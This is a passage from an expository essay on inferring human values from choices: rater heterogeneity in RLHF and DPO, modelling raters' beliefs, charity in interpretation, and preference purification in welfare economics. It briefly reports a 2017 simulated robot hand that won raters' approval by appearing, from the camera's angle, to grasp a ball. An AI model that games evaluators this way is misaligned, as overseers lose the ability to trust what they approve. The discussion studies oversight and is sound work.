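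Pooled comparisons don't show which groups of raters exist either. If half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Yet nobody in the first population likes B best, whereas half of the second does. Having each rater rank all three responses would distinguish the populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives the general result that rankings of at least three responses are necessary, and Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for using such rankings in DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*.

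Recording which rater made each comparison also helps. Shirali and colleagues show that two comparisons from each rater are enough to partly correct DPO for differences between raters. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) describes a model that infers a new person's reward function from a few comparisons. The model assumes that her reward is a weighted sum of known features, so her choices don't have to determine a separate score for every response.

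Other researchers don't assume that a reward function exists. In Nash learning from human feedback, two language models compete to write the response that raters would prefer. Liu and colleagues prove that the result is a single response if and only if a majority prefers that response to every other. For the raters who split 55 to 45, the result is always A, and for the cycle, each response appears a third of the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes a closely related rule from voting theory. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how far, in the worst case, methods can fall short of the best average satisfaction. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee, whereas RLHF can fall short without limit if developers don't draw the compared responses independently from one distribution.

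### Raters who miss something

A rater's choice also depends on what she notices. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models her log odds of picking one response over another as the gap in reward multiplied by her attention to it, plus a default, which is her tendency to pick one response regardless of the reward. If she picks longer responses 73% of the time, her log odds are 1. A longer response may be worth 1 more to her, with full attention and no default. Or it may be worth 1 less, with full attention and a default of 2 in favour of longer responses. The paper proves that any rewards and any levels of attention fit the choices if the defaults are chosen to match, much as any reward function fits observed behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. More comparisons of the same kind don't help, and a prior can only make some explanations more probable than others.

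Raters can misjudge behaviour even when they pay attention. In a 2017 experiment, raters watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from the camera's angle it appeared to be holding the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as a response to what the rater believed had happened instead of what did happen.

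They describe behaviour by a list of features. Let $f_i$ be how much of feature $i$ the behaviour really contains, $b_i$ how much the rater believes it contains, and $w_i$ how much she values it. Then

$$\text{her rating} = \sum_i w_i b_i, \qquad \text{the true value to her} = \sum_i w_i f_i.$$

A developer who knows what she believes can use her ratings to solve for the weights, then calculate the true values from the weights and the real features. In the main analysis, she gives numerical ratings instead of comparing pairs.

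In a simplified version of their example, a programmer rates code. She gives 3 to code that works and 4 to code that works and is simple, so she values working code at 3 and simplicity at 1. The code she rated 3 has a security flaw that she didn't notice. Because she never believed she was looking at a flaw, her ratings are consistent with any value she might place on flaws, and a reward function that favours them would fit perfectly.

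Now she sees another piece of working code, notices its flaw and rates it −2. Her weight on flaws must be −5, so the code she rated 3 is also really worth −2 to her. A developer who assumed that she notices everything would find no solution, because two pieces of code with the same features have different ratings. With a correct model of her beliefs, there is exactly one solution, even though she still hasn't noticed the first flaw.

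In general, the remaining ambiguity consists of changes to the feature weights that would alter the true value of some behaviour without altering any of the evaluator's ratings. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible behaviour are a weighted combination of the feature lists she believed she saw. A restriction on the weights can also replace a missing observation. In another example, they infer a child's taste in stories without learning directly how the child feels about scary ones, by assuming that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

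Developers are unlikely to know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré prove that a more flexible model of her beliefs is enough if it can reproduce every combination of ratings and true values that the correct model allows, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model's internal representations, but their work is theoretical and they don't test this.

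If the model of the programmer's beliefs is wrong, her ratings can be misleading even when the model fits them. Suppose she gives a 3 both to safe working code and to working code with a flaw she missed. A developer who thinks she saw the flaw will infer that she doesn't mind flaws, and will train the language model accordingly.

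## Whose values the assumptions carry

Anyone who infers what a person wants from what she did adds assumptions. Some are conventions, like measuring in metres instead of feet. Others are guesses about her that could be wrong, and a few are opinions about what is good for her. They are easy to confuse because they can all take the same mathematical form. Setting a reward to zero may only fix the starting point of a scale, or it may amount to assuming that being locked in one town is as pleasant as being locked in another.

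### A test for assumptions

An assumption is a convention if nobody would decide differently when the observer replaced it with another that fits the behaviour equally well. If somebody would, the assumption is either an empirical hypothesis or a value judgement. It is an empirical hypothesis if the facts about the person, including everything she would do and say in any circumstances, would settle it, and a value judgement if two people could agree on all those facts and still disagree about it.

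Armstrong and Mindermann divide the ambiguity in value learning along similar lines. They call it representational if it never changes what is best, and experimental if watching an optimal person in enough environments would remove it. They add a third kind, which comes from not knowing how rational the person is.

An adviser to the traveller with two towns might use the smallest sum of squares as a regularizer. While the border stays open, all the rules for picking a reward function give the same advice about where to go, so the choice of rule is a convention. If the border is about to close, the same regularizer is a hypothesis, because it and the state-only rule can disagree about whether she should pay to move to B, and evidence could decide between them. The smallest sum of squares predicts that she would still set off 75% of the time if she were locked in A, while the state-only rule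 predicts 50%. This test assumes that the exponential formula is right and that her wants stay the same after the closure.

A prior is a hypothesis even when the person's own record can't test it. Take the tenant who pays 10 more for a flat that is both quiet and central. One observer's prior implied that quiet was worth 2 to her, and another's that it was worth 8. If a developer offered her a quiet flat far from the centre for 5 more than a noisy one there, the two observers would give her opposite advice. Her past choices can't show which of them is right, but her response to the new flat could, and so could a survey of tenants in cities where quiet flats are not always central. The observers might disagree about which of those tenants resemble her, but that is also a question about whose choices predict hers.

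The planner assumption is different because new evidence may not settle a disagreement about it. Suppose one observer thinks a driver misses turnings by mistake and wants her navigation system to remind her. Another thinks she likes the longer road and shouldn't be nagged. With the reminder, she misses the turning on 1 trip in 100 instead of 15 in 100. The second observer can reply that the reminder pushed her onto the short road and that her unprompted choices show her real taste. If she says that she always meant to turn, he can reply that people say what sounds sensible. Interpreting each new fact still requires deciding which of her actions reflect her values.

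Hardly anyone would side with the second observer. But giving more weight to choices made after a reminder is a value judgement, and in other cases it is controversial. Someone might give less to charity whenever a screen reminds her of her overdraft, and reasonable people could disagree about whether the reminder corrected a mistake or caused one.

A value judgement can be uncontroversial. Infante and colleagues describe energy markets in which competing suppliers sell identical products under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. They think it unobjectionable to assume that these customers would rather pay less. The test sorts assumptions by what could settle them, not by how many people accept them.

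### Wants as facts

If some assumptions are value judgements, then observing what people do can't by itself establish what a machine ought to do for them. Armstrong and Mindermann interpret their theorem this way. A serious rival view is that a want is a state of somebody's mind. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, accordingly treats values as psychological facts. Whether the driver forgot her turning is then a question about her memory, and inferring her wants from her behaviour is the familiar problem of inferring a hidden cause from evidence.

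That is a good answer for forgetting, but it leaves the value judgement for a later stage. In one of de Font-Reaulx's examples, a woman wants to smoke only because she wrongly believes that smoking hardly affects her health. All the facts about her mind are known, but whether a machine should help her smoke is still an open question, which de Font-Reaulx does not answer.

Armstrong has suggested that part of this dispute is about emphasis. One side points out that a conclusion doesn't follow without a certain assumption, and the other replies that the assumption is obviously true. Both then use it. The practical issue is whether designers notice that they are using it. His example is a program that detects clickbait. The programmers collect articles that people are likely to click on but wouldn't really want to read, then adjust the program until its results look right. Every adjustment adds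 their own opinion of what readers really want, though they experience it as debugging.

### Charity

Philosophers of language studied an older form of the problem. In the 1970s Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who hears a completely unfamiliar language and has to work out what the speaker means and what she believes from what she says, which depends on both. In one of his examples, a companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl. Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or he may use "yawl" for what others call a ketch. Davidson compared this with choice, which depends on both beliefs and desires.

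Davidson's solution was the principle of charity. The interpreter assumes that the speaker is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, and works out the meanings from there. Davidson argued that this assumption isn't optional, because if a creature seemed to be wrong about nearly everything, there would be no reason to think it had beliefs at all.

In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis posed a version of the problem closer to value learning. He supposed that an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how those facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. One of his constraints is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Many absurd combinations of beliefs and desires would meet that constraint, so Lewis also required charity. Roughly, Karl should want what the interpreter would have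 wanted after living Karl's life. Lewis later stressed that charity can require attributing mistakes, because a man who has lived under deceptive conditions ought to have false beliefs.

Charity rules out the reading that the woman who left her umbrella at home on a rainy morning wants to be wet and hurt and therefore tries to get dry and safe. Nobody who had lived an ordinary life would want to be wet and hurt. Lewis also wrote that a proof that all the known constraints allowed two perfect but different interpretations would show only that some constraints were still undiscovered. His followers could say the same of Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which shows that fit is not enough when it is the only constraint.

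However, interpreters who apply charity judge other people by their own standards. An interpreter who has never had a reason to fast may mistake another person's week of religious fasting for a sign of illness. Imagining oneself in that person's life is supposed to correct this, but then the interpreter must know what he would want after a lifetime in another religion. Charity is also better at excluding monstrous readings than at choosing between two sensible ones. For example, it doesn't determine whether a woman who planned to give birth without an anaesthetic, then asked for one during labour, was wiser when she planned or when she asked.

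*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests assuming that people are resource-rational, meaning that they make good use of limited time and brainpower. For example, acting from habit saves the effort of planning when time is short. This assumption amounts to a scientific version of charity. An observer who starts from it expects particular mistakes in particular situations and gives more weight to choices that people thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this may avoid the ambiguity that a preference for simplicity leaves.

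Much of this is a hypothesis that experiments can test, since it predicts where errors should occur. But giving more weight to longer thought requires a judgement about which choice to respect. People can deliberate their way into a bad marriage, and to say that their considered choice represents them better than their first reaction is to make that judgement. Resource rationality might also explain many biases as good use of limited computation in some ancestral environment, but Armstrong and Mindermann object that this would assume people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they consider certainly false.

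### Borrowing assumptions from people

Armstrong is more optimistic than his theorem might suggest. He has pointed out that a normative assumption can be short even if the preferences it helps to find are complicated. For example, an observer could scan a machine's program for one part that turns histories into numbers and another that chooses actions to make those numbers large. If the observer finds both, it reports the numbers as the machine's reward function. This rule takes only a few lines, but a human brain isn't laid out like this, so an observer using the rule would find nothing there.

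Armstrong proposes taking the assumptions for inferring human values from humans themselves. In the poker example, Alice calls a bet either because she wants Bob's money or because she wants Bob to win. Some readers objected that her behaviour elsewhere would soon show which, such as how she responds when he flirts or what she confesses to her friends. Armstrong replies in *Figuring out what Alice wants* that these readers interpret those scenes using assumptions that nearly all humans share. A being could want Bob to win and yet flirt, confess and play exactly like someone who wants money, though it wouldn't be human as people understand humans. Value learning is therefore "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", because designers can extract the assumptions that people already make about one another instead of working them out from first principles.

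A critic replied in the discussion of that essay that people's habits of interpretation are no easier to extract than their wants, since both have to be inferred from behaviour or brains. Armstrong agreed, but he didn't think either task was insoluble. He also saw an advantage in learning the habits, because an observer who has learned them can infer anybody's wants, while learning one person's wants doesn't help to infer another's.

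When pressed for a definition, Armstrong suggested that people imagine situations and label parts of them as better or worse, and that their preferences are built from these labels. The critic answered that somebody still has to decide which labels count, because when Alice imagines what Bob would like, her brain contains labels that are his and not hers. Somebody also has to decide whether a reflex expresses a value. Armstrong thought that a person's attitude to her reflexes does but the reflexes themselves don't, which may be sensible but is another normative assumption.

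Language models offer a shortcut because they are trained on many descriptions of what people did and why. Armstrong tried this with GPT-3, an early model, using two cases that no formula for rationality would have told apart. In both prompts, the chess champion Garry Kasparov made a weak move, but in one he was playing a computer for a prize of \$700,000, and in the other he was playing his young daughter, whom he wanted to encourage. According to GPT-3's output, Kasparov wanted to win the first game and probably cared more about his daughter's enjoyment in the second.

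There are still two reasons to doubt borrowed assumptions, however capable the model: people interpret behaviour differently, and they can be talked out of their views on rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study by Joan Miller in which Americans attributed the same behaviour more to a person's character and Indians more to her circumstances. Such differences change what an observer infers about a person's wants. If a man drives past a hitchhiker, an observer who looks to character will conclude that he doesn't care about strangers, while one who looks to circumstances will conclude that he was late. In another study, some participants changed their minds when Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with them about which choices in a well-known puzzle were rational.

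Armstrong replies that these differences are small compared with the range of interpretations the theorem allows. People nearly everywhere can tell that someone is angry, or that drink impairs judgement. This supports using shared assumptions in familiar cases, but he expects them to work badly in unfamiliar ones, which is a serious limitation for a machine that might change how people live.

The second doubt is that training a model introduces further choices. A reader who repeated the Kasparov test got sensible answers from a later version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback, but a wide range of unhelpful ones from the original version. The sensible reading of Kasparov thus depended partly on what raters had approved of. Developers chose those raters and pooled their votes. The usual way of pooling favours the response with the best average record, even where most raters prefer another.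 An observer who takes normative assumptions from such a model also adopts these decisions.

Tests of whose outlook a model reflects also need care. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) quotes a warning by Khan and colleagues that narrow experiments and selective use of evidence can give an incomplete picture of how well language models match different cultures.

### The inner rational agent

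Economists who advise governments have to give advice before these questions are settled. Many of them treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the preferences behind them, an approach the philosopher Daniel Hausman named "preference purification".

Infante and colleagues argue that behavioural welfare economics relies on a strange picture of a human being, in which a perfectly rational agent sits inside a psychological shell that gets in its way. Nobody has described the psychology of this inner agent. Economists who use this approach assume that the agent is rational and that its wishes are the person's true ones.

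Their main example is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given a mug and said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups would end up with either a mug or money, but the median value was \$3.12 for the choosers and \$7.12 for the sellers. The wording of the offer hardly seems a good reason to value a mug twice as highly. But that doesn't show whether \$7.12 is too high or \$3.12 is too low, so an economist who purifies these preferences has to pick a value that correct reasoning doesn't determine.

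*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* states the conflict as a set of principles it calls axioms. The first of the two that matter most here is that what is good for a person doesn't depend on how somebody describes her options. The second, consumer sovereignty, is that what she chooses is what is good for her. If both were true, her choices couldn't depend on the description either, but the students' valuations did. Economists therefore have to decide which principle to rely on when they infer what is good for someone from her behaviour. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, conclude that theorists must be explicit about the values they endorse.

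Defenders of purification deny that it requires an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes rational reasoning from rational structure, which is a matter of whether someone's attitudes fit together. On the structural account, a person's purified preferences are her existing preferences made coherent, and no inner agent has to revise them. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also defends such theories against the objection. The structural account avoids the strange psychology, but it doesn't settle how much a mug is worth to a student, because she would be coherent whether she always valued it at \$3.12 or always valued it at \$7.12.

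Perhaps neither valuation is a mistake. A writer on a London School of Economics blog points out that desires such as those for health and for tasty food are vague, and there may be several permissible ways to trade them off. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers chose a free snack for the following week. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often. In the blog writer's view, both an apple and a chocolate bar are within the range of what is good for such a worker, unless there is specific evidence of an error such as a false belief.

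### Doing without hidden preferences

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid the question of what people really want by defining welfare in terms of choice alone. An option $x$ is better for someone than $y$ if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available, whatever the circumstances of the choice. If she sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, they argue that economists should accept the ambiguity.

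Suppose a student would value the mug at \$3.12 as a chooser and \$7.12 as a seller. At \$8 she takes the money in both situations, so the money is better for her. At \$2 she takes the mug in both, so the mug is better for her. At \$5 her choice depends on the situation, so the criterion doesn't rank the two options.

The criterion has no cycles as long as the person always chooses something from any finite menu. If $x$ were better than $y$, $y$ better than $z$, and $z$ better than $x$, then someone offered all three would have to choose nothing, because each option is worse than another on the menu.

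According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, this approach needs no potentially unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives, but the analyst must still decide which features of a situation belong to the options and which are only circumstances. If owning the mug makes giving it up a real loss, then "keeping my mug" and "receiving a mug" are different options, and the student was never inconsistent. If every circumstance counted as part of the option, each option would occur in only one situation, and choices would give no guidance about any other. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would still be there if somebody else chose on the person's behalf. A red car would still be red, for example, but the moment at which the person makes the choice would no longer exist. They accept that analysts may draw the line elsewhere, and count it as an advantage that their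 method shows exactly where such analysts disagree.

They also let economists leave out choices that a person made while confused or manipulated, which requires the same judgement again. Bernheim and Rangel say that when someone prefers one option in advance and the other when the moment comes, as the woman in labour did, economists can't tell from patterns of choice which preference to trust.

If economists exclude no choices, the criterion can defer too much to what people choose. A woman who owns an umbrella but forgets it every rainy morning never chooses to carry it, so getting wet would count as better for her. Bernheim and Rangel could exclude her choices on those mornings, but they would need a reason to call those choices confused. They avoid assuming an inner rational agent by adopting the principle that choices deserve respect because they are choices. This principle is a value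 judgement, though an attractive one with a long history in economics.

### Whether there is a reward to recover

All these positions allow for a true answer that the observer might miss. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that there always is one. They argue that people construct preferences when they need them, from reasons and from values such as honesty, beauty and health, rather than storing them in their heads. In their account, a person first evaluates her options by several standards, then weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides.

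Sometimes people can't rank two options by weighing the values at stake. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither and yet not find them equal. If they were equal, a small payment for moving should make her prefer to move, but for many people it wouldn't. A reward function can't represent this because it gives each option a number, so either one option ranks higher or the two tie.

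In the language of inverse problems, this is a failure of existence, which is a deeper problem than a bad fit. An observer who applies Tikhonov's penalty to this woman's choices will get two numbers, and one will probably be larger. If she has a hidden preference, the result is a guess at it. Otherwise, the penalty has produced a ranking where she had none, and no later evidence about her present wants could show that the ranking is wrong.

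The view also changes the purpose of training a language model on human feedback. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that raters usually judge how well a response meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. Developers learn little from these judgements about what the rater wants from life. On this account, the training teaches the model the norms of a role, such as that of a good assistant, rather than recovering a reward function from anybody's head, and people should negotiate those norms openly.

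In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. About 82% used preferences as a stand-in, 87% relied on maximizing utility in some form, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values the system should follow. The researchers conclude that the field has adopted a theory of human nature from economics, largely without discussing it, and recommend learning from anthropologists, who see values as belonging to particular societies and situations.

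The figures need some caution. Smart and colleagues collected works that cited four influential papers, most of which train models on human preferences, so the sample was likely to be full of preferences. The works date from 2016 to 2024. Two readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, and only 53% of the time on whether its idea of values was "thin" or rooted in a social context. Leaving "values" undefined can also be harmless if raters only have to recognize a polite answer.

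Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly concede that a single number for each option can work well in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are generally willing to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. The dispute is mainly about machines that assist someone across her whole life.

De Font-Reaulx gives the best reason to think that there are values to recover from behaviour. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that this person doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, even though the cousin may never have considered the matter. The prediction works because people want most things for the sake of other things, in this case health and safety. He also cites evidence from neuroscience that brains compute expected values in a common currency. If so, preferences that people construct on the spot may still come from something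 stable.

He agrees that the usual methods look for it in the wrong place. An observer who sees a woman get a flu vaccination may conclude that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself, the same mistake as with the student who revises only because of the exam. Recording that she wants the vaccination to avoid flu prevents this error. He and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues both want machines to learn people's reasons, but they disagree about whether those reasons always add up to a single number.

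### Choosing which errors to risk

Even a plain hypothesis can involve a value judgement once somebody has to act on it. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of their work, because evidence never proves a hypothesis completely and they must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. How strong it should be depends on how serious a mistake would be. He thought it obvious that a claim that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient needs more evidence than a claim that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

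Let $p$ be the probability that the driver missed her turning by mistake. Suppose that, on a scale of annoyance, an unwanted reminder counts as 1 for her and an unwanted detour as 10. A reminder is worthwhile if $10p > 1 - p$, that is, if $p$ is above about 9%. Suppose the car can also take the turning by itself, and that an unwanted takeover counts as 40. A takeover is worthwhile only if $10p > 40(1-p)$, so $p$ has to be above 80%. At $p = 50\%$ the car should remind her but not take over, so whether it should treat the missed turning as a mistake depends on which action it is considering.

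Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let others weigh the consequences of being wrong. This is good but limited advice for value learning. A designer who reports that $p$ is 50% imposes less on the driver than one who reports that the driver loves the longer road.

Rudner had anticipated this reply, and pointed out that someone who reports a probability has to accept that the probability is right. His point has more force here than in most sciences, because $p$ depends heavily on the designer's prior and assumed error rate. More recently, Heather Douglas has argued that such choices also enter before anyone calculates a probability. In her example, pathologists in studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical, had to classify borderline growths on slides of rat livers. Classifying these growths as malignant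 rather than benign makes the chemical look more dangerous. Raters face a similar choice when they label doubtful responses as harmful or harmless.

When the error level is unknown, the choice of regularization strength also reflects someone's values. A weak penalty may lead the model to treat the driver's lapses as wishes, while a strong one may lead it to dismiss an unusual wish as a lapse. The designer can use cross-validation to find which strength best predicts her next trips, but this doesn't account for the difference between sending her on a detour and denying her a say in where she goes. A company worried about complaints of nagging would set the strength differently from a driver who keeps getting home late.
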